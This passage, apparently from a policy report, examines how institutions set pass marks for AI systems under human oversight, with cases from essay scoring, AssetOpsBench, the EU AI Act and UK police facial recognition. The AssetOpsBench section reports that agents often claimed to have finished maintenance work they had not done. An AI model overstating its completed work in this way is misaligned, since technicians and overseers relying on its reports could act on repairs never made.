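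This approach gives a provider a reason to keep improving a system after a good result, which a fixed mark does not. But "reasonably practicable" is not a number that a system can fail to reach, and the organisation that judges what is reasonable is often the one that would have to pay. The approach could also let a dangerous system through because every remedy was expensive. British safety regulators therefore treat some risks as normally unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them.

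The benefits office can use more than one of the four. For example, it could set an absolute limit for wrongful refusals, use parity for the overall error rate, and require every practicable precaution even if the system passes.

### Severe errors and affected groups

An average can improve while the service gets much worse for some of the people who depend on it. These invented figures have the same overall error rates as the non-inferiority test:

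| Kind of claim | Claims a year | Wrong decisions, caseworkers alone | Wrong decisions, AI with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45,000 | 1,350 (3.0%) | 990 (2.2%) |
| Income from several jobs | 4,000 | 300 (7.5%) | 320 (8.0%) |
| Income from abroad | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 250 (25%) |
| All | 50,000 | 1,750 (3.5%) | 1,560 (3.12%) |

The office makes 190 fewer mistakes, but a claimant with income from abroad is now two and a half times as likely to get a wrong decision. This increase barely affects the average error rate because that group makes up only 2% of the caseload. Like any unweighted error rate, the average also counts a wrong payment date the same as a wrongful refusal. The office therefore needs a separate limit on severe errors and a minimum standard for each affected group.

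The institution cannot apply the half-point margin to every group, because some groups make too few claims. If both processes got 10% of the claims with income from abroad wrong, a test with that margin would need about 44,500 such claims in each arm, and only 1,000 arrive in a year. With a margin of five points, it would need about 450 in each arm. If five points is too much risk to place on these claimants, caseworkers should keep deciding their claims without AI.

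The system should pass only if it meets every limit. The correct decisions that 360 people with simple claims now get do not make up for the wrong ones that 150 people with income from abroad now get. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, advice from a company that sells AI services, recommends balancing criteria against each other and recording the reasons. This is sensible while the office is setting its limits, but after the test it would let a team excuse whichever limit the system had missed.

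A rule with several limits makes a good system more likely to fail. If a good system has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent limits, it has only a 59% chance of meeting all five. The office should respond by keeping the list of limits short and using larger samples, not by relaxing the limits.

### The marks used in automated essay scoring

School testing is one of the few fields with explicit pass marks for replacing human judgement with software. Williamson, Xi and Breyer's 2012 framework requires evidence on five points: whether the software suits the test's purpose, whether it agrees with human scorers, whether its scores relate to independent measures, whether those scores are consistent across tasks and test forms, and how its use affects students, including particular groups.

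Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three numerical marks from that framework that testing organisations widely use:

- The quadratic weighted kappa between software and human scores is at least 0.70. This is a version of Cohen's kappa in which a disagreement counts by the square of its size, so a two-point gap weighs four times as much as a one-point gap.
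- That kappa is less than 0.10 below the kappa between two human scorers.
- The average software score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

The limit of 0.10 requires parity, within a margin. The usual reason for 0.70 is that a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variation in scores (0.7² = 0.49), but this doesn't explain why half is enough for a decision about a student. Casabianca and colleagues also found a test question on which automated scores easily met the marks, with a kappa of 0.86, but poorly predicted the average score that human raters would give. The scores' squared error was only 25% lower than that from giving every student the same average score.

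Casabianca and colleagues deliberately worsened the automated scores on one question and traced the effect on students' final results. This is a better way to choose a pass mark because it starts from the consequences.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows the marks in use on 9.7 million written answers. Software alone scored about 72% of them, and people scored the rest. On a large random sample, all eight essay questions passed the 0.70 mark, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.92. But software and people gave the same score to only 49% to 61% of essays, on scales of 0 to 4 or 0 to 6, and their scores differed by at least two points on 7% to 13%. Software and people can therefore disagree about many individual students even when kappa is high.

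For short answers, Texas also required that the software's rate of exact agreement with people be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. One grade 10 question failed this test on 1,919 answers that the agency had held back from development, where the software's rate was 7.1 points below the human rate. On the full random sample of 45,037 answers, the gap was 4.6 points, and the agency reports that every question met its criteria there. But about a quarter of the answers in the larger sample had been used to build the scoring model, which may have inflated the software's agreement rate. A deployer has to specify both the pass mark and the sample used to decide the result.

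More states are adopting such systems. World Journal's *AI評分學生作文 新州全州測驗引批評*, a report in Chinese, describes New Jersey's new tests for 2026, in which AI scores essays and short answers and people score the ones it flags.

A system can meet a limit on average error and still make serious mistakes in individual cases. In Massachusetts in 2025, a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). Almost any limit on the average would permit that error rate, which is below one in 500. But one essay that deserved a six out of seven had received a zero, and the errors were discovered because a teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores and reported them.

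Texas schools asked the state to rescore 64,489 reading tests in spring 2026, about three times as many as the year before. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that more than 13,300 scores, or 21% of the requests, went up. This percentage is not an error rate, because schools choose which tests to send and, as Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains, a review can raise a score but never lower it. People had given 42% of the scores that later rose, so the figures also don't show that software is worse than people. High rescoring rates did not persuade a Texas court, which ruled against a group of districts in July 2025, Longview News-Journal reports.

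### The 85-point mark of AssetOpsBench

AssetOpsBench tests AI agents on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and scores them on six criteria: task completion, retrieval accuracy, checking of results, correct order of steps, clarity, and hallucination (making things up). Hugging Face's *AssetOpsBench* (2026) sets the threshold for deployment readiness at 85 points and reports that no model reached it. The best, GPT-4.1, scored 68.2 for planning and 72.4 for execution. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, but a buyer may still want to use the 85-point mark.

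The paper gives no reason for choosing 85. Justifying it by parity would require knowing how maintenance engineers score on the same tasks. Justifying it by an absolute limit or a cost-benefit calculation would require linking the missing 15 points to damaged machines, injuries or wasted repairs. Without such a link, developers can use 85 as a target, but a factory can't judge from it whether an agent is safe to use.

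A combined score can also hide a serious fault. If the total were a plain average of the six criteria, an agent with full marks on five of them and only 10 out of 100 for avoiding hallucination would score exactly 85. Overstated completion, in which an agent claims to have finished work that it has not, made up 23.8% of the failures analysed in the paper. A factory should set a separate limit for such claims, since a technician who believes one may start a machine that nobody has repaired.

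*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) also combines several measures into one score. One version of a facial recognition system scored 0.71 out of 1 and was rated "restricted", which permits use under closer oversight, even though its false negative rates differed by 42 percentage points between demographic groups. The weights in the formula are a matter of judgement, and no single set produces all three scores Alsayed reports.

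### When a small shift reverses the decision

Alsayed's main concern is how sensitive a deployment decision can be to a threshold. In his example, the threshold is the confidence level at which facial recognition software gives a positive answer. He rates the system "restricted" at thresholds from 0.72 to 0.78 and "deployable" from 0.78 to 0.90, so raising the threshold from 0.77 to 0.79 would lift the restrictions. The only difference he describes between the two ranges is that disagreement among fairness measures is "relatively stabilised" in the first and "stabilised" in the second, which is a weak basis for such a sharp boundary.

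A pass mark can have the same effect. With 3,000 claims in each arm, the benefits office's upper limit was 0.38 points, so AI with review passes at a margin of 0.5 and fails at 0.35. The confidence level can also change the result. The pneumonia trial used a two-sided 90% interval, which has the same upper end as the office's one-sided 95% limit. The HIV trial used a stricter two-sided 95% interval, which would raise the office's upper limit to 0.53 points, so the system would fail at a margin of 0.5 on the same data. As with clean samples, the test plan has to specify which convention applies.

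Before the review starts, the office can check how easily its decision would change by calculating the verdict for several plausible error rates, margins and confidence levels. If the verdict keeps changing, it can plan a larger sample. Afterwards, it should report the upper limit alongside the verdict, because a pass with an upper limit of 0.49 points deserves more caution than one with a limit of 0.1.

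Some institutions recheck results close to a cutoff. In 2025–26 Texas automatically rescored the essays of students who were within one point of the next performance level. In Northside, a San Antonio district, this affected 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Giving students the benefit of the doubt is defensible, but doing the same for an AI system would shift the risk onto the people it affects. If the office plans an extra sample for systems that narrowly fail, it should therefore plan one for systems that narrowly pass.

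## Who sets the pass mark

The deployer usually has to set the pass mark itself, because laws and standards on human oversight rarely contain one. Legislators require oversight to be effective and risk to be acceptable, but they leave the provider and the deployer to decide how many errors that allows. A benefits office, for example, will find duties in the law, some advice on method and a list of people who must sign.

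| Actor | What it usually fixes | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | A duty, such as effective oversight | How many errors overseers must catch |
| Regulator | Advice on method, and penalties afterwards | The result that counts as good enough |
| Standards body | A method of testing and documenting | The same |
| Provider | Numbers, such as the accuracy it declares | Whether they suit a particular office |
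| Deployer | The pass mark, the staffing and the release | Whether the people affected would agree |
| Court | Whether someone broke a duty in one case | What number would have satisfied the duty |
| Professional board | Who may sign, and with what care | How accurate the software must be |

Professional boards license people, so they can discipline a doctor who signs notes without reading them, but they have no obvious power over the software that wrote the notes. This becomes awkward when software takes over licensed work. In Utah, it has led to a licensing-board dispute over AI that renews prescriptions.

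### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to essential benefits, so the Act would cover the invented benefits office if it were in the EU. Articles 9, 14 and 15 set requirements for the system that the provider must meet, and Article 26 sets duties for the deployer.

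Under Article 9, the provider must identify the system's risks and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined in advance. The Act therefore requires something very like a pass mark but lets the provider set it. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including public benefits, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

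Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and makes the provider declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. If a provider declared that 96% of its system's drafts are correct, the office would know to expect 2,000 wrong drafts a year, but not whether that is too many.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

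None of the four articles sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A caseworker who catches 30% of wrong drafts and one who catches 95% could both have a certificate, a stop button and the authority to use it. Since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, a regulator could argue that 30% is too low, but it would need to find a standard elsewhere.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out a mismatch in these duties. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, and it controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also cause the bias, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will only add a warning to the manual, which they argue would not make oversight effective if it changed nobody's behaviour.

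Their reading fits the wording of Article 14, but it would be hard to enforce. One wrong approval cannot prove automation bias, since the caseworker might have made the same mistake without the AI system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, such as the information given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions. An office that ran a seeded-error test before release could offer much better evidence.

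Laux and Ruschemeier also consider whether a number chosen by the provider binds the deployer. In an example they take from Langer and colleagues, the provider of hiring software declares that the system selects minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. An employer then invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the provider's test, although inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. They conclude that the overseer would not have to adopt the provider's measure and should instead consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. By the same reasoning, an office whose provider declares 96% accuracy can treat the figure as useful evidence, but it still has to decide what its claimants are owed.

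The only number in Article 14 is how many people must check a remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each catches 70% of wrong matches and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 91%, but the second person adds little if the same resemblance misleads them both. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

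#### Dates and standards

These duties do not yet apply to the benefits office. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as public benefits, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14.

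Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so the committee that writes it has considerable influence. The European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI. ISO/IEC 42105, the international project on human oversight, is described in its title as guidance, which means recommendations rather than requirements.

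Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, though they doubt that standards can settle all the difficult questions of value. Their doubt seems justified, because a committee of engineers can specify how to count missed errors but has no special knowledge of how many wrongful refusals a country should tolerate.

AESIA's guide to Article 14 gives detailed official advice but no numerical pass mark. It proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training to see whether staff notice the errors. In one example, a system that helps grant aid to families proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the correct range.

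This is effectively a seeded-error test, and it measures whether officials correct errors as well as whether they detect them. But AESIA does not say how many errors to plant, how rare they should be or what share an official must catch. It also confines the mode to test environments, because an error planted in live work could become a real one. An office that mixes test drafts into its normal queues therefore goes beyond the guide.

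For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action before it is taken. It advises against review after the fact because the harm may be hard to reverse. In its aid example, an official has to validate every amount. A benefits office that moved simple claims to retrospective review would depart from AESIA's guide, however good its test results were. The guide is not legally binding, but the office should expect a supervisor to ask about the departure.

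### Sign-off in the United States and Canada

The main rules for US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must complete an impact assessment and test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If the vendor keeps the model closed, the agency can test it by sending queries and observing the answers. The agency must also train the system's operators, provide suitable human oversight, monitor the results and offer a way to appeal.

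The memorandum is more specific about responsibility than about performance. The impact assessment must include an independent review and record who accepts the risk. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary. This makes it possible to find out who allowed an exception, but the agency still chooses both the pass mark and the exceptions.

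Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had put these practices in place. The memorandum sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so these documents cannot show that overseers catch enough.

Canada ties the amount of human involvement to the harm a decision could do. Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department completes a questionnaire about its system, which produces an impact score as a percentage of the maximum:

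| Impact level | Score | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | The same |
| III | 51–75% | People take part at defined points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Above 75% | The same |

As issued in 2019, the directive also required the deputy head of the department to approve a Level III system and the Treasury Board to approve a Level IV system. Requiring more senior approval when the stakes are higher is sensible, because a project manager should not be able to accept a risk of irreversible harm on behalf of the whole government.

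The Canadian scores measure the stakes, not the quality of review, so a caseworker who approves every Level III draft unread still counts as having made the final decision. The scoring also gives the department some influence over its own obligations. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk, the questionnaire takes 15% off the system's impact score. A system that scores 55% would then fall from Level III to Level II, and the department could let it decide alone. The measures may well justify the lower level, but the score does not show that they work.

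### Thresholds in British police facial recognition

British police chiefs raised a threshold to reduce bias, then lowered it when officers complained. The case is unusually well documented, partly because journalists obtained internal papers.

Police forces can compare a picture of an unknown person, for instance from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. *Summary* (Home Office, 2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates, but also some right ones. The Home Office, the interior ministry, provides the system together with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which represents the heads of police forces. In winter 2023 they commissioned independent tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's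 measurement institute.

The laboratory photographed 401 people, who were actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 images. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports these results:

| Person in the picture | Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.8 | Wrong candidate returned, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
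|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0% | 87% |

The "wrong candidate" columns cover searches for people who were not in the database, so any result was a mistake. At a threshold of 0.8, the wrong-candidate rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9 there were no wrong candidates, but the software found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, compared with nearly 100% when the laboratory applied no threshold.

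People in the custody database bear the risk of a low threshold, because the software may propose them as suspects. A high threshold puts more of the risk on victims of crime. It may also affect missing people, whom the police sometimes identify with the software. At a threshold of 0.9, the software was less likely to find a Black person than a white one.

#### How the police chiefs changed the threshold

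Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer investigative leads, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of a later official inspection, says that chief constables heard of the higher threshold in November 2024 and that the NPCC lowered it later that month.

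Both accounts agree that the NPCC made the change and withdrew it after its own members complained. In its papers, the NPCC accepts that the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex, but describes "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

The complaint deserves to be taken seriously because, at 25,000 searches a month, a drop from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match, and some of those matches would have been correct. But that figure doesn't show how many of the lost leads were useful. In the laboratory, a threshold of 0.9 removed only about 8% of the correct matches. If the NPCC's higher setting was similar, either most of the lost leads pointed to the wrong person, or real pictures are so much worse than the laboratory's that correct matches also scored low. The National Physical Laboratory notes that image quality may require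 a different threshold. Officers could have found out which explanation was right by investigating a random sample of the lost leads.

The result at 0.9 also needs some caution. The 3,914 searches returned no wrong candidates, but the true rate could still be almost 0.1%, or even higher because the searches involved only 401 people. The real database is also about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, so it contains more people who happen to look alike.

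The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold, so it is probably well below 0.9.

#### Human review as the justification

The Home Office defends the lower threshold by saying that people check every result. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and neither may treat a match as evidence. This could be an adequate safeguard, but the laboratory tested only the software. Its report therefore does not show how often these checks catch wrong matches, or whether officers are equally good at rejecting them for Black women and for white men.

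The later inspection gives some reason for doubt. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reports in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a match through further enquiries. Biometric Update reports that nearly two-thirds of the 779 database users who answered a Home Office survey could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the true share may differ. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, and by November 2025 forces had reported none.

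Outside bodies had little chance to object at the time. The data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only in the week before the statement, more than a year after the police chiefs did, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, the association of police and crime commissioners, most of whom are elected to hold forces to account, called the bias "concerning" when the test results came out, a year after the threshold had gone back to its lower level.

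#### Live cameras and the courts

Police also use facial recognition on live video, with different software and thresholds. Independent testing of the live system came earlier. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that a scientist from the laboratory told MPs the system showed a bias against Black people at low thresholds, which he believed the police did not use. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the tests and noted that the differences between groups were not statistically significant at thresholds of 0.6 or above.

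Even so, each police force sets its own threshold for a facial recognition match. London's Metropolitan Police used at least 0.6 and moved to 0.64 in July 2024. South Wales Police also uses 0.64, and an officer who wants to go lower must give a full rationale. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that no judge has to approve a lower threshold. In the same article, Scotland's biometrics commissioner complains that police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework".

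Essex Police uses a threshold of 55 on its supplier's own scale. An earlier impact assessment promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, but Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this figure came from tests of another company's software. The force later paused its deployments over possible accuracy and bias risks. At a threshold of 55, its software found 89% of the people it was looking for in the laboratory's test but 50.7% in a trial with paid actors, so the same threshold can produce quite different results in different conditions.

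In the Bridges case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found that police had a legal framework for using live facial recognition, but that South Wales Police had not fully complied with privacy, data protection and equality law in two pilots, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023). In a later consultation paper, the Home Office lists the independent tests among the steps the police took in response.

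The judgment therefore led to better evidence, but the court did not set a threshold. The equality duty requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the effects of its actions on different groups. An authority can consider a bias carefully, record its reasons and keep using the system. After the tests of the custody database, the NPCC updated its equality assessments and reissued its training and guidance.

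The government plans a law on police facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* says that forces would have to show evidence from independent tests that their systems do not discriminate, and that a new body could pause deployments. Replacement software for the custody database should become available in 2027, and the Home Office says it can run without significant differences between groups. If it performs as well on real pictures, the police will no longer face such a hard trade-off, but someone will still have to decide what counts as a significant difference.

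### The dispute over who should decide

Technical experts have a good claim to choose the threshold itself. As the Essex case shows, a score of 0.6 in one company's software has no fixed relation to 0.6 in another's, and a threshold of 0.64 set by law could be wrong after the next software update. Experts can also explain the drawbacks of each setting.

Measurement scientists have no more authority than anyone else to decide which harms are acceptable. The National Physical Laboratory gives three definitions of an equitable system: its performance is identical across groups, differs by an amount that is not statistically significant, or differs in a way that has no consequence for the people concerned. Choosing among these definitions means deciding what people are owed. The second also depends on the size of the test, because even a large difference may not be statistically significant in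 a small sample. In the laboratory's test of the Essex software, recognition rates ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, but the demographic differences were not statistically significant.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants Parliament to impose strong safeguards and objects to police using the technology "without any democratic oversight". The case for democratic authority is strong where the state can arrest someone or refuse them housing support, because the people affected cannot choose another provider. But legislation is slow, and the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales observes that the technology is being deployed before laws are in place to govern it. A majority may also care little about errors that fall mainly on a minority, so courts and equality law have to limit what it can choose. Parliament could set a maximum rate of wrong matches for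 every group and leave experts the technical problem of finding a threshold that achieves it.

Others would give a say to the people affected by the system's errors. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups. Her example of what can happen without them was a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. When advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told it would be too hard to measure. A council that included disabled applicants would at least have made that omission harder to defend.

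Consultation can also give people little influence. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop that frontline workers and community members rarely have the power to shape how AI is measured, even when developers involve them. If a claimants' group first sees the benefits office's test plan after the contract is signed, it can comment on little more than the wording of letters. It could contribute far more by helping to set the severity weights, since its members know what a late payment does to a family, though it has no particular advantage in calculating the sample size. The office would also have to check whether the group represents all claimants, including the 1,000 with income from abroad.

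The provider has the clearest conflict of interest. Under the AI Act it judges the residual risk of its own system and declares the system's accuracy, and a lenient standard helps it sell the system. But it also knows the software best, and it may lose customers or pay damages if the system fails in use, so its judgement has some value. Moving the decision to the deployer would not make it independent, because deployers have a conflict too. The benefits office saves money if the system passes, and the police forces that complained about the higher threshold wanted the leads.

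#### Institutionalised distrust and its cost

Johann Laux generalises from such conflicts in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that institutions should treat the human overseers of AI as democracies treat their officials. Democracies assume that any official may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, so they hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions rather than rely on finding trustworthy officials. Laux proposes six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competence, accountability before courts and other bodies, and transparency.

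These principles would have required the NPCC to publish its reasons for the police threshold and to share the decision with a body that gained nothing from more leads. Its permission to use the lower setting would also have expired after a fixed time. In the benefits office, the same principles would prevent the manager who signs the release from also choosing the reviewers and rewriting the pass mark.

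Distrust should arguably be proportionate to the risk. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks", and software that suggests meeting times doesn't need a committee's approval. But the institution may be the one that judges what is proportionate. The Act allows the second check of a biometric match to be waived in policing, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest. Urgent cases may justify this, but exempting a whole field is hard to reconcile with the idea that safeguards should be stronger where the harm is greatest.

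Cost is a more serious objection. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told the workshop that cost is a significant barrier to evaluation and heavily influences which assessments institutions carry out. Every extra reader or committee also makes claimants wait longer. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to reject correct outputs, which harms the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

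These objections are convincing against requiring a second reader for every draft, but much less convincing against requiring justification and transparency. Publishing a threshold and a page of reasons would have taken the NPCC very little effort, and the data protection regulator could then have questioned the reversal in 2024 instead of learning about the bias a year later.

The benefits office could adopt the easy principles everywhere and apply the more demanding ones only to critical errors. An elected council or minister would set the maximum number of wrongful refusals after hearing from claimants. A statistician outside the project would design the test, and a named official who is not responsible for the savings would sign the release. If caseworkers then complained that the pass mark was holding back too many good drafts, the office would check a random sample of those drafts and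 publish the result. Only the council or minister who set the pass mark could change it.

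## Checking the benchmark before relying on it

A pass mark is useless if the score measures the wrong thing, even if an elected council set the mark after hearing from claimants. **Construct validity** is how well a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. **Predictive validity** is how well the score forecasts results in actual use.

Suppose the invented benefits office counted a draft as correct whenever it matched a caseworker's decision on the same claim last year. The score would lack construct validity because it would measure resemblance to past decisions, including the 3.5% that were wrong. If experienced reviewers judged the drafts instead, but only for claims with neatly typed documents, the score might measure the quality of those drafts well. It might still have poor predictive validity, because many claimants send blurred photographs.

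The office can look for such faults with six checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | What the office does | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat review | Reviewers judge the same drafts again some weeks later | Verdicts that change from one reading to the next |
| Expert examination of coverage | Specialists compare the test with a list of what the job involves | Kinds of claim or error that the test leaves out |
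| Degraded systems | The office tests software that it has deliberately damaged | A pass mark that a bad system can meet |
| Comparison with real outcomes | The office compares reviewers' verdicts with appeals and corrections | Verdicts that miss errors found later |
| Shadow trial | The software drafts live claims, but nobody uses the drafts | Test claims that are easier than real ones |
| Independent repeat | Outsiders run the test with their own reviewers and cases | Results that depend on who ran the test |

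### Faults in published benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its developers concluded.

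Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for ideas like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter included at least some cases because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

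Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, to show how convenient test cases can mislead. The exam uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger ones. A benefits office would have the same problem if it took its test claims from a training manual in which everyone earns a round sum on the first of the month.

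The percentages are approximate. When experts reviewed 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on the kappa scale. The review also stops at 2024 and may miss benchmarks that companies published themselves. Still, the gaps it found are common enough that a deployer should ask for evidence of validity before relying on a published benchmark.

### Repeat reviews and coverage

Suppose the office's reviewers judge 100 drafts and find four wrong. A month later they judge the same drafts without seeing their earlier verdicts, and again find four wrong. The error rate is 4% both times, but if only one draft was judged wrong both times, the reviewers changed six verdicts and have no stable view of which drafts are wrong. The office should therefore compare the verdicts draft by draft. It should also run the software twice on the same claims, because a language model can produce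 different drafts from the same file.

Consistent verdicts are of limited use if the test covers only part of the job. To check its coverage, the office can ask a caseworker, an appeals lawyer and a claimants' adviser to list the situations the office handles and the ways a decision can go wrong. They should write the list before they see the test, so that the test doesn't limit what they think of. The office then matches each test claim to the list. If the list includes households where someone has recently died but no test claim involves such a household, the score provides no evidence about them.

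The experts should also look for anything the test measures by accident. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for models. If the office's scoring program rejects a correct date because the software wrote out the month in words, the error rate partly measures formatting.

Researchers with scores for many systems can also compare tests with one another. A valid test should give similar results to other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less similar results to tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to examine 56 AI benchmarks. An office with one system and one test has too few scores for this comparison.

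### Systems that should fail

The office can check the test by deliberately damaging the software and seeing whether the damaged version fails. Suppose 500 claimants a year qualify for a disability supplement, and the office tests a version that leaves the supplement out of every draft. The original software already gets 4% of those claims wrong, so the damage adds about 480 wrong drafts a year and raises the overall error rate from 4% to just under 5%. If the test allows an error rate of up to 5%, the damaged version could pass, even though it would deny the supplement to everyone entitled to it. The office would then know that it needs a separate limit for missing supplements.

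It can also withhold information, such as payslips, from the software. If the error rate hardly changes, either the test claims are too simple to require the payslips or the software was not using them.

A test of caseworkers should fail both someone who approves every draft and someone who objects to every draft. Someone who objects to every draft flags every seeded error, so a test that counted only flagged errors would give them a perfect score.

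*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends a related check for hospitals. Before a system moves beyond silent testing, researchers should document how it performs on poor inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal. This check tests the system's limits rather than the benchmark's ability to detect a bad system, which is the purpose of testing a deliberately damaged one.

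### Comparison with real outcomes

Before release, the office can test its reviewers on old decisions that a tribunal has already ruled on. It might take 30 decisions that the tribunal overturned and 30 that it upheld, remove the rulings from the files, and ask the reviewers to judge each decision. If the reviewers approve 15 of the 30 overturned decisions, they have missed half of the errors that the tribunal found, and the software's true error rate is probably higher than the rate measured against their judgement. After release, the office can make the same comparison with new appeals.

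Appeals can't show how many errors there are in total. A claimant who receives too much money has little reason to appeal, and one who has never heard of a supplement will not notice that it is missing. The office still needs a random sample to estimate the total.

### Medical chatbots with and without people

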